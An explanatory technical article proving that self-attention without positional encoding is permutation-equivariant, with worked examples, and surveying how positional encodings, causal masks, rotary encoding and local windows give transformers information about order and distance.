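# Why self-attention ignores spatial arrangement, and how positional encodings represent distance

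## Background on attention, permutations and distance

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a list of vectors and returns a list of the same length, in which each vector also contains information from the others. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and engineers have since applied it to images, audio, molecules and 3D scans. Self-attention, the step that moves information between the vectors, compares only their contents. If two words in a sentence or two pieces of a photograph swap places, self-attention on its own computes the same result for each as before. Designers therefore usually add a positional encoding, meaning any signal that depends on an item's position. The best-known encodings were designed for words in a line. Images and volumes have more than one dimension, and an encoding that works well along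 a line can misrepresent the distance between two positions in them.

### From data to a list of vectors

A token is one item of a transformer's input in vector form. For text, a program first cuts the string into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) uses the example "My grandma makes the best apple pie", which gives 36 tokens when cut into characters, counting the final period, and 7 when cut into words. Current practice lies in between, using whole common words along with fragments such as "cious" and "ing". Each vocabulary item has a number, which picks out one vector from a learned table. In an example from *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025), the pieces of "Hello, world, !" become the numbers 7592, 2088 and 999, and then three vectors. The lookup depends only on the item, so "pie" gets the same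 vector at the start of a text as at the end. After the lookup, only the order of the vectors preserves the order of the sentence.

Attention compares every token with every other, so using each pixel of a 224 by 224 image as a token would require about 2.5 billion comparisons. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced the Vision Transformer (ViT), which instead cuts the image into small squares called patches and turns each into one token. An image of H by W pixels gives N = HW/P² patches of side P. With P = 16, the 224-pixel image becomes a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches, which requires about 38,000 comparisons. Each patch has 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values each, or 768 numbers in total. The model lists these numbers in a fixed order and multiplies them by a learned matrix to get the token. It also adds an extra learned vector, the class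 token, at the start of the list and predicts the image's label from that token's output.

Cutting an image this way treats spatial information differently within patches and between them. Within a patch, each pixel has its own position in the string and its own weights in the matrix, so the arrangement of the pixels affects the token. The only record of where a patch was in the image is its row number.

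A point cloud, the set of 3D points that a laser scanner might record, is already a list of N points with three coordinates each. *PCT* (Guo, Mu and colleagues, 2020) treats the cloud as a sentence and each point as a word. In the simplest version of the model, a small network shared by all points turns each point's coordinates into a vector of 128 numbers. The model leaves out the positional encoding because the coordinates are already in the token. The order of the rows is just the order in the file and has no meaning. Later systems often work with groups of points. *A Survey on Deep Learning Architectures for Point Cloud Classification and Segmentation* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to choose M well-spread points as centres, gather K points around each, and turn each group into one token, much as ViT does with image patches. Those systems then supply positional embeddings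 along with the tokens.

### Self-attention and the layers around it

Stack the n token vectors as the rows of a matrix X. Three learned matrices turn each row into three further vectors, a query, a key and a value:

Q = XW_Q,  K = XW_K,  V = XW_V

The query of token i and the key of token j together set how much token i takes from token j. The value of token j is what it takes. In the formula of Vaswani and colleagues,

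Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The product QKᵀ is an n-by-n table of scores. Its entry in row i and column j is the dot product of query i and key j: multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the results. Softmax then works along each row, raising e to the power of every score and dividing by the row's total, so that the weights are positive and sum to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying by V gives each token an average of all the values under its own row of weights.

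The division by √d is meant to help training. If the coordinates of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so without the division, scores of 8 or −8 are typical at d = 64. When scores are that far apart, softmax puts nearly all the weight on one token. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that the gradient of softmax, which training uses to adjust the model's parameters, then becomes too small to be useful.

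Here, the labels i and j only identify rows. *ITNet* (2026), which proposes a more general kind of layer, states in a proof that the score depends on feature values and not on the indices. Two tokens with the same contents get the same score whether they are next to each other or at opposite ends of the input.

A transformer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own three matrices. The 2017 model had eight heads, each with d = 64, and represented each token as 512 numbers. It joined the eight outputs end to end and multiplied the result by one more matrix. Because a single head averages everything it collects, using several lets the model capture different relations at once.

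Each layer then adds the result of attention to the token it started from (a residual connection) and normalises it, which means shifting and rescaling the token's coordinates to a standard mean and spread. Next comes a feed-forward network,

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

which in the 2017 model expands 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and returns to 512. A second residual connection and normalisation complete the layer, and the encoder, the half of the model that reads the input, stacks six of these. Later models move the normalisation around; ViT puts it ahead of each block. In all of them these surrounding steps handle one token at a time, with the same weights for every token. Only attention carries anything from one token to another, so it is the only step inside the layer where their arrangement could matter.

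### What the transformer gave up

Earlier networks had order or neighbourhood built in. A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time and updates a running summary, so a different order generally produces a different summary. The cost, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, is that each summary has to wait for the one before it, and training time grows with the length of the sequence. A convolutional network computes all its outputs at once, each from a small window. In one dimension the output at place u is

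θ₋₁x_{u−1} + θ₀x_u + θ₁x_{u+1}

with the same three weights everywhere. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021), a study of networks through their symmetries, points out that this works because a grid has a fixed order, which gives every cell a left and a right neighbour. But a window reaches only so far, and distant tokens meet only after several layers. In the convolutional translation models that Vaswani and colleagues wanted to improve on, the number of operations needed to relate two positions grew with the distance between them, linearly in one model and logarithmically in another.

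Self-attention connects any two tokens in one step and can compute all pairs in parallel, though this requires n² comparisons for n tokens. The connections no longer reflect distance, since adjacent tokens and tokens a thousand places apart are both one step away. In their survey of transformer variants, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2021) describe the transformer as an architecture with few assumptions about the structure of its data, which makes it flexible but prone to overfitting when data are scarce.

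### Permutations, invariance and equivariance

A permutation is a reordering of a list. A permutation matrix P carries it out: a square table of zeros and ones with exactly one 1 in every row and every column. Multiplying X by P from the left reorders the rows of X. With three tokens a, b and c as rows, the matrix

```
0 0 1
1 0 0
0 1 0
```

produces the order c, a, b. The transpose Pᵀ puts the rows back, so PᵀP is the identity matrix. A list of n items has n! permutations, which for the 196 patches of an image comes to about 5 × 10³⁶⁵.

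A function f is permutation-invariant if f(PX) = f(X) for every permutation matrix P, so rearranging the inputs leaves the output unchanged. Summing the rows of X is an example. A function F is permutation-equivariant if F(PX) = PF(X) for every P, so rearranging the inputs rearranges the outputs in the same way. Multiplying every row by one shared matrix Θ is an example, because (PX)Θ = P(XΘ). Invariance suits a function that gives a single output for the whole input. *Geometric Deep Learning* argues that a function with one output per item must be equivariant, because otherwise nobody could tell which output belongs to which item.

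Self-attention returns one vector per token. Without a positional encoding or a mask (a rule that bars some tokens from attending to others), it is permutation-equivariant, which can be proved in a few lines of matrix algebra. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) calls it "a set function rather than a sequence function" for this reason. Zaheer, Holston and Park (2026) write in *REViT* that self-attention treats an image's pixels as an unordered set and ignores their spatial arrangement.

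Much of the literature nevertheless calls attention permutation-invariant, usually meaning equivariant. Guo and colleagues call the whole self-attention process permutation-invariant, although their formula returns one vector per point and their segmentation network needs those separate vectors to label each point. *Point Transformer* (2020), another model for point clouds, describes the self-attention operator as "invariant to permutation". Phuong and Hutter write that without positional embeddings the representation would be permutation invariant and the model would treat sequences as "bags of words". *Clebsch-Gordan Transformer* (2025) calls transformers without positional embeddings "naturally permutation invariant" but says in the same sentence that permuted inputs give permuted outputs, which is equivariance.

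Calling a self-attention layer "permutation invariant" would be a strange claim if taken literally. A layer that was both invariant and equivariant would satisfy PF(X) = F(X) for every permutation P, so all of its output rows would be identical. Such a layer would be unsuitable for labelling points or predicting words.

Some complete models are permutation-invariant. *Set Transformer* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) stacks equivariant attention layers and then pools their outputs into a result that does not depend on their order. Similarly, if ViT had no positional encoding, shuffling an image's patches while leaving the class token in place would not change the predicted label. When a paper calls a network permutation-invariant, it helps to check whether the network returns one answer for the whole input or one per token.

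### Order, position and distance

The offset between two places is the difference between their coordinates. For an offset (a, b) in the plane, the Euclidean distance is √(a² + b²), the length a ruler would give. The Manhattan distance is |a| + |b|, the length of a walk that keeps to the two axes. Two offsets show how they differ:

| Offset | Euclidean distance | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|
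| (5, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| (3, 4) | 5 | 7 |

In three dimensions each formula gains a third term. Along a single line the two measures are equal, so the choice between them does not matter for text.

A model might have information about order, position or distance, which are easy to confuse. Order is which token comes before which. Position is a token's location, given by one or more coordinates. Distance is how far apart two tokens are. Order doesn't determine distance, just as the finishing order of a race doesn't determine the gaps between the runners. Positions determine every distance once a distance measure is chosen, but different positions can have the same distances, since shifting, rotating or mirroring a whole set of points leaves all the Euclidean distances unchanged.

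Order, position and distance are easy to confuse in a sentence because its words are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Their order determines their positions, and subtracting one position from another gives the distance between two words. In a point cloud, the order of the rows is arbitrary, and the coordinates determine the positions and distances.

A model can also encode positions without encoding distances in any convenient form. Suppose each of the 196 cells of an image grid gets its own random vector. The model can then identify every cell, but the vectors of neighbouring cells are no more alike than those of cells in opposite corners. The learned position embeddings of Dosovitskiy and colleagues start out much like this, with no information about the patches' two-dimensional positions, so the model has to learn all spatial relations between patches from scratch.

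*ITNet* gives an example of an operation that uses distance. The operation's output at a place x is the sum, over all places y, of the contents at y multiplied by the Euclidean distance from x to y. Swapping the contents of two places puts them at different distances from everything else, which changes more than the order of the outputs, so the operation is not permutation-equivariant. This argument assumes that the places stay fixed while the contents move. In a point cloud, the coordinates are part of each token and move with it, so reordering the rows preserves every distance and only reorders the outputs. A network for point clouds can therefore ignore the order of its input list and still depend on distance.

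## Proving that self-attention ignores arrangement

The proof compares self-attention on a matrix X of n token vectors with self-attention on PX, which contains the same vectors in a different order. Both calculations use the same learned matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V, with no mask and no positional encoding. *Attention Augmented Convolutional Networks* (Bello, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) states the result for the pixels of an image, and *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) gives a line-by-line proof much like the one below.

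### One attention head

The claim is that for every permutation matrix P,

Attention(PX) = P Attention(X)

Multiplying every row by one shared matrix is permutation-equivariant, so the queries become (PX)W_Q = P(XW_Q) = PQ. Similarly, the keys become PK and the values become PV.

Write S for the table of scores QKᵀ/√d. The transpose of PK is KᵀPᵀ, so the new table is

(PQ)(PK)ᵀ/√d = P(QKᵀ/√d)Pᵀ = PSPᵀ

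The P on the left reorders the rows of S, and the Pᵀ on the right reorders its columns in the same way. The score between any two tokens keeps its value but moves to a different cell of S.

Softmax then divides the exponential of each score by the total for its row. Reordering the columns changes the order of the terms in that total but not their sum, and reordering the rows moves each row along with its total. Therefore

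softmax(PSPᵀ) = P softmax(S) Pᵀ

This step would fail if the layer treated column 5 differently from column 6, for instance by multiplying each column by a factor that depended on its number.

Finally, write A for softmax(S) and multiply by the values:

(PAPᵀ)(PV) = PA(PᵀP)V = PAV

The middle product PᵀP is the identity matrix, and AV is the original output, which completes the proof. PᵀP cancels because the columns of the weight table and the rows of the value matrix have changed order in the same way, so each weight still multiplies the value of the same token.

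### Three tokens in numbers

A small case makes the steps easy to check. Let each token be a single number, with a = 0, b = 1 and c = 2, and let W_Q, W_K and W_V all equal 1. Then d = 1, and the score between two tokens is just their product. In the order a, b, c the scores are

```
0 0 0
0 1 2
0 2 4
```

Softmax turns the first row into three equal weights of 1/3, the second into 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665, and the third into 0.016, 0.117 and 0.867. Averaging the values 0, 1 and 2 with these weights gives outputs of 1.000 for a, 1.575 for b and 1.851 for c.

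Now put the tokens in the order c, a, b. The scores become

```
4 0 2
0 0 0
2 0 1
```

which are the same nine numbers with rows and columns rearranged. The first row now has weights 0.867, 0.016 and 0.117, and they apply to the values 2, 0 and 1. The result is again 1.851. The full output is 1.851, 1.000, 1.575, so each token has the output it had before.

### From one head to a whole transformer

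With several heads, the head outputs O₁, O₂, and so on become PO₁, PO₂, and so on. The layer joins these matrices side by side, which gives P times the original joined matrix. It then multiplies the result on the right by another learned matrix, so the final output is also P times the original.

The feed-forward network and the normalisation each apply the same function to every row independently, so reordering the rows before applying them gives the same result as reordering afterwards. A residual connection around an equivariant function F is also equivariant, because PX + F(PX) = PX + PF(X) = P(X + F(X)).

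Stacking layers preserves the property too. If F and G are both equivariant, then

G(F(PX)) = G(PF(X)) = PG(F(X))

and repeating the argument covers any number of layers. Cirrincione (2026), in *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers*, uses this induction to show that a transformer with no positional signal cannot solve a task that depends on word order. Adding depth does not help, because the hundredth layer has no more access to the order of the rows than the first.

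The argument depends on every token attending to every other. Romero and Cordonnier (2020), in *Group Equivariant Stand-Alone Self-Attention for Vision*, point out that if each token attends only to a neighbourhood, the layer is equivariant only to permutations that preserve the neighbourhoods. A causal mask, which hides later tokens from earlier ones, also breaks permutation equivariance.

### From equivariance to invariance

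A classifier has to turn n output vectors into one answer. The simplest way is to average them. Let Y be the matrix of outputs and **1** a column of n ones, so that the average is **1**ᵀY/n. Every column of P contains exactly one 1, which means that **1**ᵀP = **1**ᵀ, and so

**1**ᵀ(PY)/n = **1**ᵀY/n

The average is permutation-invariant. In the three-token example it is 1.475 in either order.

A class token's output also doesn't depend on the order of the patches. If the class token stays in the first row while the patches change places, the whole list has still been permuted, so the theorem applies and the first row of the output keeps its position and value. *Graphical einops* (2026) separates the two facts behind this: permuting the queries permutes the outputs, and permuting the keys and values together leaves the outputs unchanged. The class token's query stays in place, so its output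 doesn't change when the patches' keys and values move.

Some models pool with learned queries that do not come from the input at all. *Scalable Single-Cell Gene Expression Generation with Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that attention is permutation-invariant in that case. With Q fixed, the output on shuffled tokens is

softmax(QKᵀPᵀ/√d)PV = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)PᵀPV

and the permutation cancels completely.

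Other ways of producing a single answer do depend on order. If the last step concatenates all n output vectors and multiplies the result by a learned matrix, that matrix has separate weights for each row. Using only the last row's output also makes the answer depend on which input comes last. Whether a complete model is invariant therefore depends on its final step as well as its attention layers.

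### Two marked cells on a grid

Suppose a Vision Transformer cuts an image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches, where two patches contain the same black dot and the other 194 are blank. The dots can be placed in 196 × 195/2 = 19,110 ways. In 364 of these arrangements the two dotted patches share an edge, and in two they are in opposite corners of the grid, 18.4 patch widths apart.

Without a position signal, the model turns each of these images into the same collection of tokens: two copies of one vector and 194 copies of another. The placements differ only in the order of these tokens, so all 19,110 give the same pooled output. This holds for every choice of weights, so training cannot make the model output the distance between the dots. Its output for a training image labeled 1 is the same as for one labeled 18.4.

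The model can do no better than predict a constant. If all placements are equally likely and the target is the Manhattan distance, the constant with the smallest mean squared error is the average distance, 9⅓ steps. The typical (root-mean-square) error is then about 4.6 steps, and more training data or computing power can't reduce it.

Using the separate outputs instead of the pooled one does not help either. Tokens with identical contents have identical queries, so they receive the same average and their outputs are identical. At every layer, the grid contains only two different vectors, one for marked cells and one for blank cells. A model that labels each patch could learn to pick out the marked cells, but not to label one as the left dot and the other as the right.

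The pooled output can still depend on how many cells have dots, since a third dot changes the collection of tokens. In principle, the symmetry is the only obstacle to approximating a continuous function on a bounded domain. Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues proved in *Are Transformers Universal Approximators of Sequence-to-Sequence Functions?* (2019) that transformers without positional encodings can approximate any continuous permutation-equivariant function that is zero outside a bounded region. Two heads of size one and four hidden units per layer are enough. With trainable positional encodings, layers of the same size can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain, whether or not it is equivariant.

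These results show what is possible with enough layers, and the number can be enormous. One part of the construction uses δ⁻ᵈ + 1 attention layers, where δ is the spacing of a grid over the inputs and d is the number of coordinates per token. With δ = 0.1, that is 101 layers for two coordinates and more than ten billion for ten. Yun and colleagues' theorem therefore shows that a transformer with positional encodings can represent distance, but gives little indication of how easily it would learn to.

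### Shuffling during training

The same cancellation appears in the gradients. *Permutation Equivariance of Transformers and Its Applications* (Xu, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) studies a procedure that shuffles the tokens before they enter the encoder and puts the outputs back in order before the final prediction step. By the forward theorem, shuffling doesn't change the prediction. The paper also proves that shuffling doesn't change the gradient of any weight in the encoder.

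To see why, consider a layer that multiplies its input Z by a weight matrix. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for the weights is GᵀZ (up to a transpose, depending on the notation). After shuffling, it is

(PG)ᵀ(PZ) = GᵀPᵀPZ = GᵀZ

If both versions start from the same weights, every update is the same, and so are the final weights.

Xu and colleagues tested this on trained models. A Vision Transformer classified small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset with 97.65% accuracy both with and without shuffling. When they shuffled during training as well, its accuracy was 97.73%, compared with 97.75% without shuffling. A small version of the language model BERT scored 76.5% when trained with shuffling and 76.4% without it. They used the small version because a standard implementation of BERT hides filler tokens with a padding mask, which breaks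 the symmetry.

The matching scores confirm that the encoder ignores row numbers. They don't show that the Vision Transformer ignores where its patches are, because the model added its position embeddings before the shuffling, so each patch kept the code for its original place. A test of whether a trained model uses arrangement has to move the patches without moving their codes.

The symmetry also applies only to whole tokens. Shuffling the coordinates inside every token changes the result unless the weights are rearranged to match. When Xu and colleagues rearranged the weights but supplied unshuffled inputs, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 10%, the rate expected from guessing among its ten classes.

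One proposed use of shuffling whole tokens is to let a client use a server's model without revealing its images. The client shuffles the tokens before sending them, then restores the order of what comes back. In a test on celebrity photographs where the client already added random noise for protection, shuffling left accuracy at 88.8% and cut the similarity between an attacker's reconstructions and the originals from 0.457 to 0.167, where 1 means identical.

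### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about an operation on a list of vectors, and the vectors themselves may contain information about position. *MIST* (2026), a model that predicts gene activity at spots in a tissue sample from microscope images, is a good example. Its inputs are a table F of image features and a table of coordinates, here called C, with one row per spot in each. The model finds each spot's nearest neighbours by distance and is still permutation-equivariant, in the sense that

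f(PF, PC) = P f(F, C)

As in a point cloud, each row keeps its coordinates when the rows are reordered. The proof requires that the rule for choosing between equally distant neighbours not depend on their row numbers.

Writing coordinates into the patches would solve the two-dot problem for the same reason. The two marked tokens would differ, and different placements of the dots would no longer be reorderings of the same tokens.

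Ordinary photographs also contain clues to how their patches are arranged. Sky tends to be at the top, and lines often continue from one patch into the next, so a model could in principle work out some of the arrangement, as a person does with a jigsaw puzzle. Cirrincione accepts that contents can vary with position but adds that a permutation-equivariant architecture cannot use this to produce position-sensitive outputs. That is right if "position" means the row number, with the contents held fixed, but such a model can still learn something about where things are in typical images. The grid of dots is a clean test because its blank patches have no such clues.

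Permutation equivariance does not determine whether a Vision Transformer without positional encodings treats a rotated photograph like the original. If each pixel were a token, a quarter turn would only permute the tokens. *Inherent Trade-offs when Enforcing Correct Data Symmetries in Multi-head Self-attention* (2026) describes how, with patches, the turn also rotates the pixels inside each patch, which changes the tokens themselves.

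The proof assumes that a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, but rounding on a computer can make this false. In standard double precision, (10¹⁶ + 1) + 1 gives 10¹⁶, while (1 + 1) + 10¹⁶ gives 10¹⁶ + 2. Park, Park and Hwang (2026) proved in *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers* that, with suitably chosen weights, a transformer without positional encoding can use such differences to recover the order of its tokens when all tokens are distinct and the machine adds from left to right. It still cannot tell which of the first two tokens came first, because a + b equals b + a even with rounding.

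This result concerns weights that someone could construct, and it gives no reason to think that ordinary training finds them. It also does not cover the grid of dots, where most tokens are identical. In practice, shuffled inputs should give outputs that agree up to small rounding errors, so a test for equivariance should allow for those errors.

A computer has checked the proof of this result in exact arithmetic, which makes it about as secure as a mathematical result can be. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for defining neural networks in Lean, a language in which software verifies every step of a proof. The TorchLean file *Permutation Equivariance of Self-Attention (No Positional Encoding)* contains the theorem for a single self-attention operation.

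The formal proof takes the same approach as the one above. It treats a permutation as a renumbering of the tokens and shows that softmax, matrix multiplication and transposition are all compatible with it. Softmax needs extra care because practical code first subtracts a number from all the scores in a row to avoid overflow. This subtraction cancels over the real numbers, so the proof can use the plain formula. The proof covers the mathematical definition of attention but not the fast GPU routines that would run it, which George and colleagues treat as outside code.

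### Which symmetries an encoding keeps

The proof also shows what a positional encoding has to change. In the simplest case, the encoding adds a number B_ij to the score between places i and j. The places keep their numbers when the tokens move, so the score table for the shuffled input is PSPᵀ + B. The rest of the proof needs this to equal P(S + B)Pᵀ, and it does if

PBPᵀ = B

So attention keeps a permutation when that permutation leaves the table B unchanged. Take three places in a row and let B contain the distances between them:

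```
0 1 2
1 0 1
2 1 0
```

Reversing the positions leaves the table unchanged, but swapping the first two changes it, because the distance from the first position to the third goes from 2 to 1. Attention with this encoding therefore gives each token the same output when the sequence is reversed, but can give different outputs when two neighbours are swapped.

Romero and Cordonnier's general form of the rule also covers rotations and other transformations of space: attention is equivariant to a group of transformations if its positional encoding is invariant to them.

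| The encoding depends on | Attention keeps |
|---|---|
| nothing (the same code everywhere) | all permutations |
| the offset between two places | shifts |
| only the distance between them | shifts, rotations and reflections |
| each place separately | in general, neither permutations nor shifts |

Using no encoding is equivalent to using a constant one, so the theorem about permutations corresponds to the first row of the table. *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)* (2026) uses the same principle in its attention layers, making the attention scores invariant to the chosen rotations and reflections.

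An invariant encoding guarantees the symmetry, but an encoding that lacks the symmetry only allows the model to break it. If the learned weights cancel the encoding out, every permutation remains a symmetry. On a finite grid, a shift pushes some cells over the edge, so the rule for shifts is exact only if the grid has no edges or wraps around. Only eight permutations of a 14 by 14 grid preserve every distance: the four rotations by multiples of 90 degrees and four reflections.

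With a distance encoding, the score between the two marked cells can depend on how far apart they are, and so can the pooled output. But the encoding doesn't capture direction, since a dot three cells to the left gets the same code as one three cells above. Romero and Cordonnier preserve direction by running attention with several rotated copies of a direction-sensitive encoding and keeping the results separate, so that rotating the image rearranges the results predictably. On a dataset of rotated handwritten digits, their model reached 96.37% accuracy with shifts alone, 97.46% with four rotations and 97.97% with twelve. With sixteen, accuracy fell slightly to 97.66%. They suspect that the 28-by-28-pixel images are too coarse for finer angles to matter.

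## Checking what reveals position before any encoding is added

A model with no positional encoding can still respond to arrangement. The proof of permutation equivariance assumed that every token attends to every other and that a token's vector depends only on its own contents. Real models often break one or both assumptions. Language models restrict attention with masks and windows, and some vision models use convolutions to mix neighbouring pixels or patches. The patches of a photograph also contain hints about how they fit together. Some of these features reveal the order of the tokens, while others reveal something closer to distance.

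### The causal mask

A causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Models that generate text one token at a time need it in training, because otherwise a prediction could draw on the very tokens it is supposed to predict. The mask adds a table to the attention scores, with 0 where attention is allowed and −∞ where it is not, and softmax turns −∞ into a weight of zero. For three tokens the table is

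```
0  −∞  −∞
0   0  −∞
0   0   0
```

Permuting the tokens permutes attention's outputs in the same way when the permutation leaves the mask unchanged, but any actual reordering changes a causal mask. The mask's last row is all zeros, though, so the last token attends to every token, as it would without a mask. Reordering the earlier tokens only reorders the terms of its weighted average, so in a single masked layer the last token's output is the same for every order of the tokens before it.

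A second layer removes this symmetry. *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (Irie, 2025) compares the sequences a, b, c and b, a, c. In the first layer, the first token's output depends only on a in one sequence and only on b in the other. Each output summarises the prefix ending at its token, and these prefixes differ between the two sequences. When the last token averages these summaries in the second layer, its output can differ too.

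The three-token example from the proof shows the effect. With a = 0, b = 1, c = 2, all weight matrices equal to 1, and no residual connections or feed-forward networks, two masked layers give:

| Order | Outputs of layer 1 | Last output of layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.000, 0.731, 1.851 | 1.677 |
| b, a, c | 1.000, 0.500, 1.851 | 1.628 |

The last output of the first layer is 1.851 in both rows, and only the second layer separates them.

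The mask reveals nothing if all the tokens are identical, because an average of identical vectors is the same however many there are. A special token at the start of the text fixes this. Suppose its value is 1, every other token's value is 0, and a head gives equal weight to everything it can attend to. The output at position i is then 1/i, which identifies the position exactly. But the differences shrink along the sequence, from about 0.009 between the outputs at positions 10 and 11 to about a millionth between those at positions 1,000 and 1,001.

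The mask can reveal position even before training. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes a test on a masked model with random, frozen weights and random input vectors. A probe, a small network trained to read a property from a model's internal vectors, could estimate each token's position, and it was more accurate when the model had more layers. A simple explanation is that the mask lets the token at position i average only the first i vectors. If those vectors are independent, the variance of their average is proportional to 1/i, so it shrinks along the sequence.

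### Language models without positional encodings

Irie traces the finding that language models can perform well without positional encodings to 2019, when Irie and colleagues trained such models with 12, 24 and 42 layers. Many later papers credit Haviv, Ram and colleagues, who tested more datasets and model sizes in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022). They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave the same uncertainty, so lower is better. With 1.3 billion parameters, a model without encodings reached 13.10, compared with 13.05 for learned position vectors and 12.93 for the sinusoidal encoding of 2017. The best result, 12.51, came from ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to distance. The gaps are small, but the model without encodings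 came last in every comparison.

Haviv and colleagues also trained probes to predict each token's position, from 0 to 1,023. Probes on the first layer did no better than chance, but positions became readable within four layers, and by the middle of the network the probe did about as well as on a model with learned position vectors. Its predictions were less accurate later in the sequence, as expected if the signal behaves like 1/i. The model also used this information. When the experimenters shuffled the tokens before a randomly chosen one, the average loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11, no better than the loss of 10.8 from guessing uniformly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

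Small models show the same ability. In *Breaking Symmetry When Training Transformers* (Zuo and Guerzhoy, 2024), a six-layer model without positional encodings learned three-digit addition with 99.59% accuracy, against 100% with learned encodings. The task depends on order because 123+456 and 321+546 contain the same digits but have different sums. Zuo and Guerzhoy suspected that residual connections help the model keep track of position. Removing these connections from the fourth layer cut accuracy to 69.13% without encodings, but only to 99.75% with encodings. This result fits their suspicion, but the removal might just make training harder, and they call the evidence inconclusive.

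Several current language models use explicit positional encodings in only some of their layers, or in none. The usual encoding in open models is rotary encoding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of query and key coordinates by angles proportional to position. According to Raschka (2026), in *Understanding Positional Embeddings in Modern LLMs*, SmolLM3 omits RoPE from every fourth layer, while Tiny Aya and Arcee Trinity use it in layers with a local window and omit it from layers that attend to the whole text. Kimi K3 omits it from every layer, and Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, knows of no earlier frontier-level model that does so. Kimi K3 gets order information from some of its layers as well as from the causal mask. These layers use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which reads the tokens in order and updates a running state, much as a recurrent network does.

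Encodings can also be useful in training and then become unnecessary. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Sakana AI trains models with encodings, removes the encodings, and retrains briefly, using less than 1% of the original training budget. The resulting models handle longer texts than before. According to the paper's theoretical analysis, attention patterns are hard to learn from scratch without encodings because gradients vanish.

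### What a mask can express, and what rotary encoding adds

One way to measure what a mask provides is to ask which sets of strings a model can recognise. According to *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025), if a transformer with neither a mask nor an encoding accepts a string, it also accepts every reordering of that string. *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) works out what a causal mask adds, and what rotary encoding adds to the mask, for models that store numbers with fixed precision and use the same weights for strings of every length.

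With only a mask, these models can express exactly the conditions built from "at some earlier place". They can therefore recognise strings that begin with a, because these have an a with nothing before it, but not strings of even length or strings that end with a, the last of which requires looking exactly one place back from the end.

The theorem is compatible with the probes that read positions from a model without encodings, because it covers all lengths and the probed texts had 1,024 tokens. At fixed precision, 1/i and 1/(i + 1) eventually round to the same number, so a count based on them stops working.

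The abilities that rotary encoding adds depend on its angles. If every rotation repeats after a whole number of tokens, the model can also test remainders, such as whether a token's position is even. The abstract by Jerad and colleagues in the conference programme omits this condition, which standard rotary angles do not meet because they never repeat exactly. With standard angles, a head can pick out the token exactly k places back, but only up to a length that depends on numerical precision. At one radian per token, for example, 44 tokens make almost exactly seven full turns, so a token 44 places from the target scores within 0.02% of the target, and low-precision arithmetic cannot distinguish the two.

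Jerad and colleagues then trained models on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on lengths from 41 to 500. On strings of even length, the best model without encodings scored 50%, which is chance, while a rotary model with repeating angles was perfect up to length 500. Standard rotary encoding did not generalise perfectly on this task at any tested value of its base, the constant that determines the angles. On strings ending in *a*, it beat the models without encodings at six of the seven bases.

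Rotary encoding's bias toward nearby tokens also did some harm. On strings beginning with a, models without encodings stayed perfect up to an average length of 470.5, while the averages for standard rotary models ranged from 146.9 to 402.9. On strings containing ab, the averages were 92.9 without encodings and between 46.1 and 61.9 with rotary encoding. This result is surprising because recognising ab requires looking exactly one place back, which in theory a mask alone cannot do at every length. But training may not find the weights that the theory allows. Sinusoidal encodings with repeating values have the same theoretical power as repeating rotary ones, but the models trained with sinusoidal encodings failed on both periodic languages.

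### Local attention windows

With sliding-window attention, each token attends only to the most recent w tokens. During generation, each new token replaces the oldest one in the window, which reveals order even if the model ignores the arrangement inside the window. Suppose the window contains a, a, b and the model generates another b. If the counts are then one a and two b's, an a must have left. The parity of each count (odd or even) is enough to identify the token that left, because its departure changes the parity of its count.

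Li, Mao and Teng (2026) use this in *Rethinking the Role of Positional Encoding* to prove that a sliding-window transformer without encodings is Turing complete, or able in principle to carry out any computation. The proof treats the window as a queue and recovers each item as it leaves. It allows the window to grow when a computation needs more memory, and its method of computing parity needs more numerical precision for longer windows. The transformer still has no access to distances inside the window. Li and colleagues point out that shuffling all the tokens in it except the newest would not change the next token.

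Windows can reveal distance in another way, through their overlap. Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, study language models that alternate window layers with full-attention layers, where the full-attention layers have no encoding ("NoPE"). In an untrained model, attention weights are roughly equal and token contents roughly uncorrelated, so a window layer's output is close to a plain average of w values. Two tokens d places apart share w − d of those values, and the cosine similarity of their outputs is about

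1 − d/w

until it reaches zero at d = w. Under full causal attention, the averages at places i and i − d share almost all their terms when i is large. Their similarity is about √((i − d + 1)/(i + 1)), which hardly changes with d.

| Tokens apart | Window of 64 | Full causal attention, i = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.984 | 0.9995 |
| 10 | 0.844 | 0.995 |
| 64 | 0 | 0.968 |

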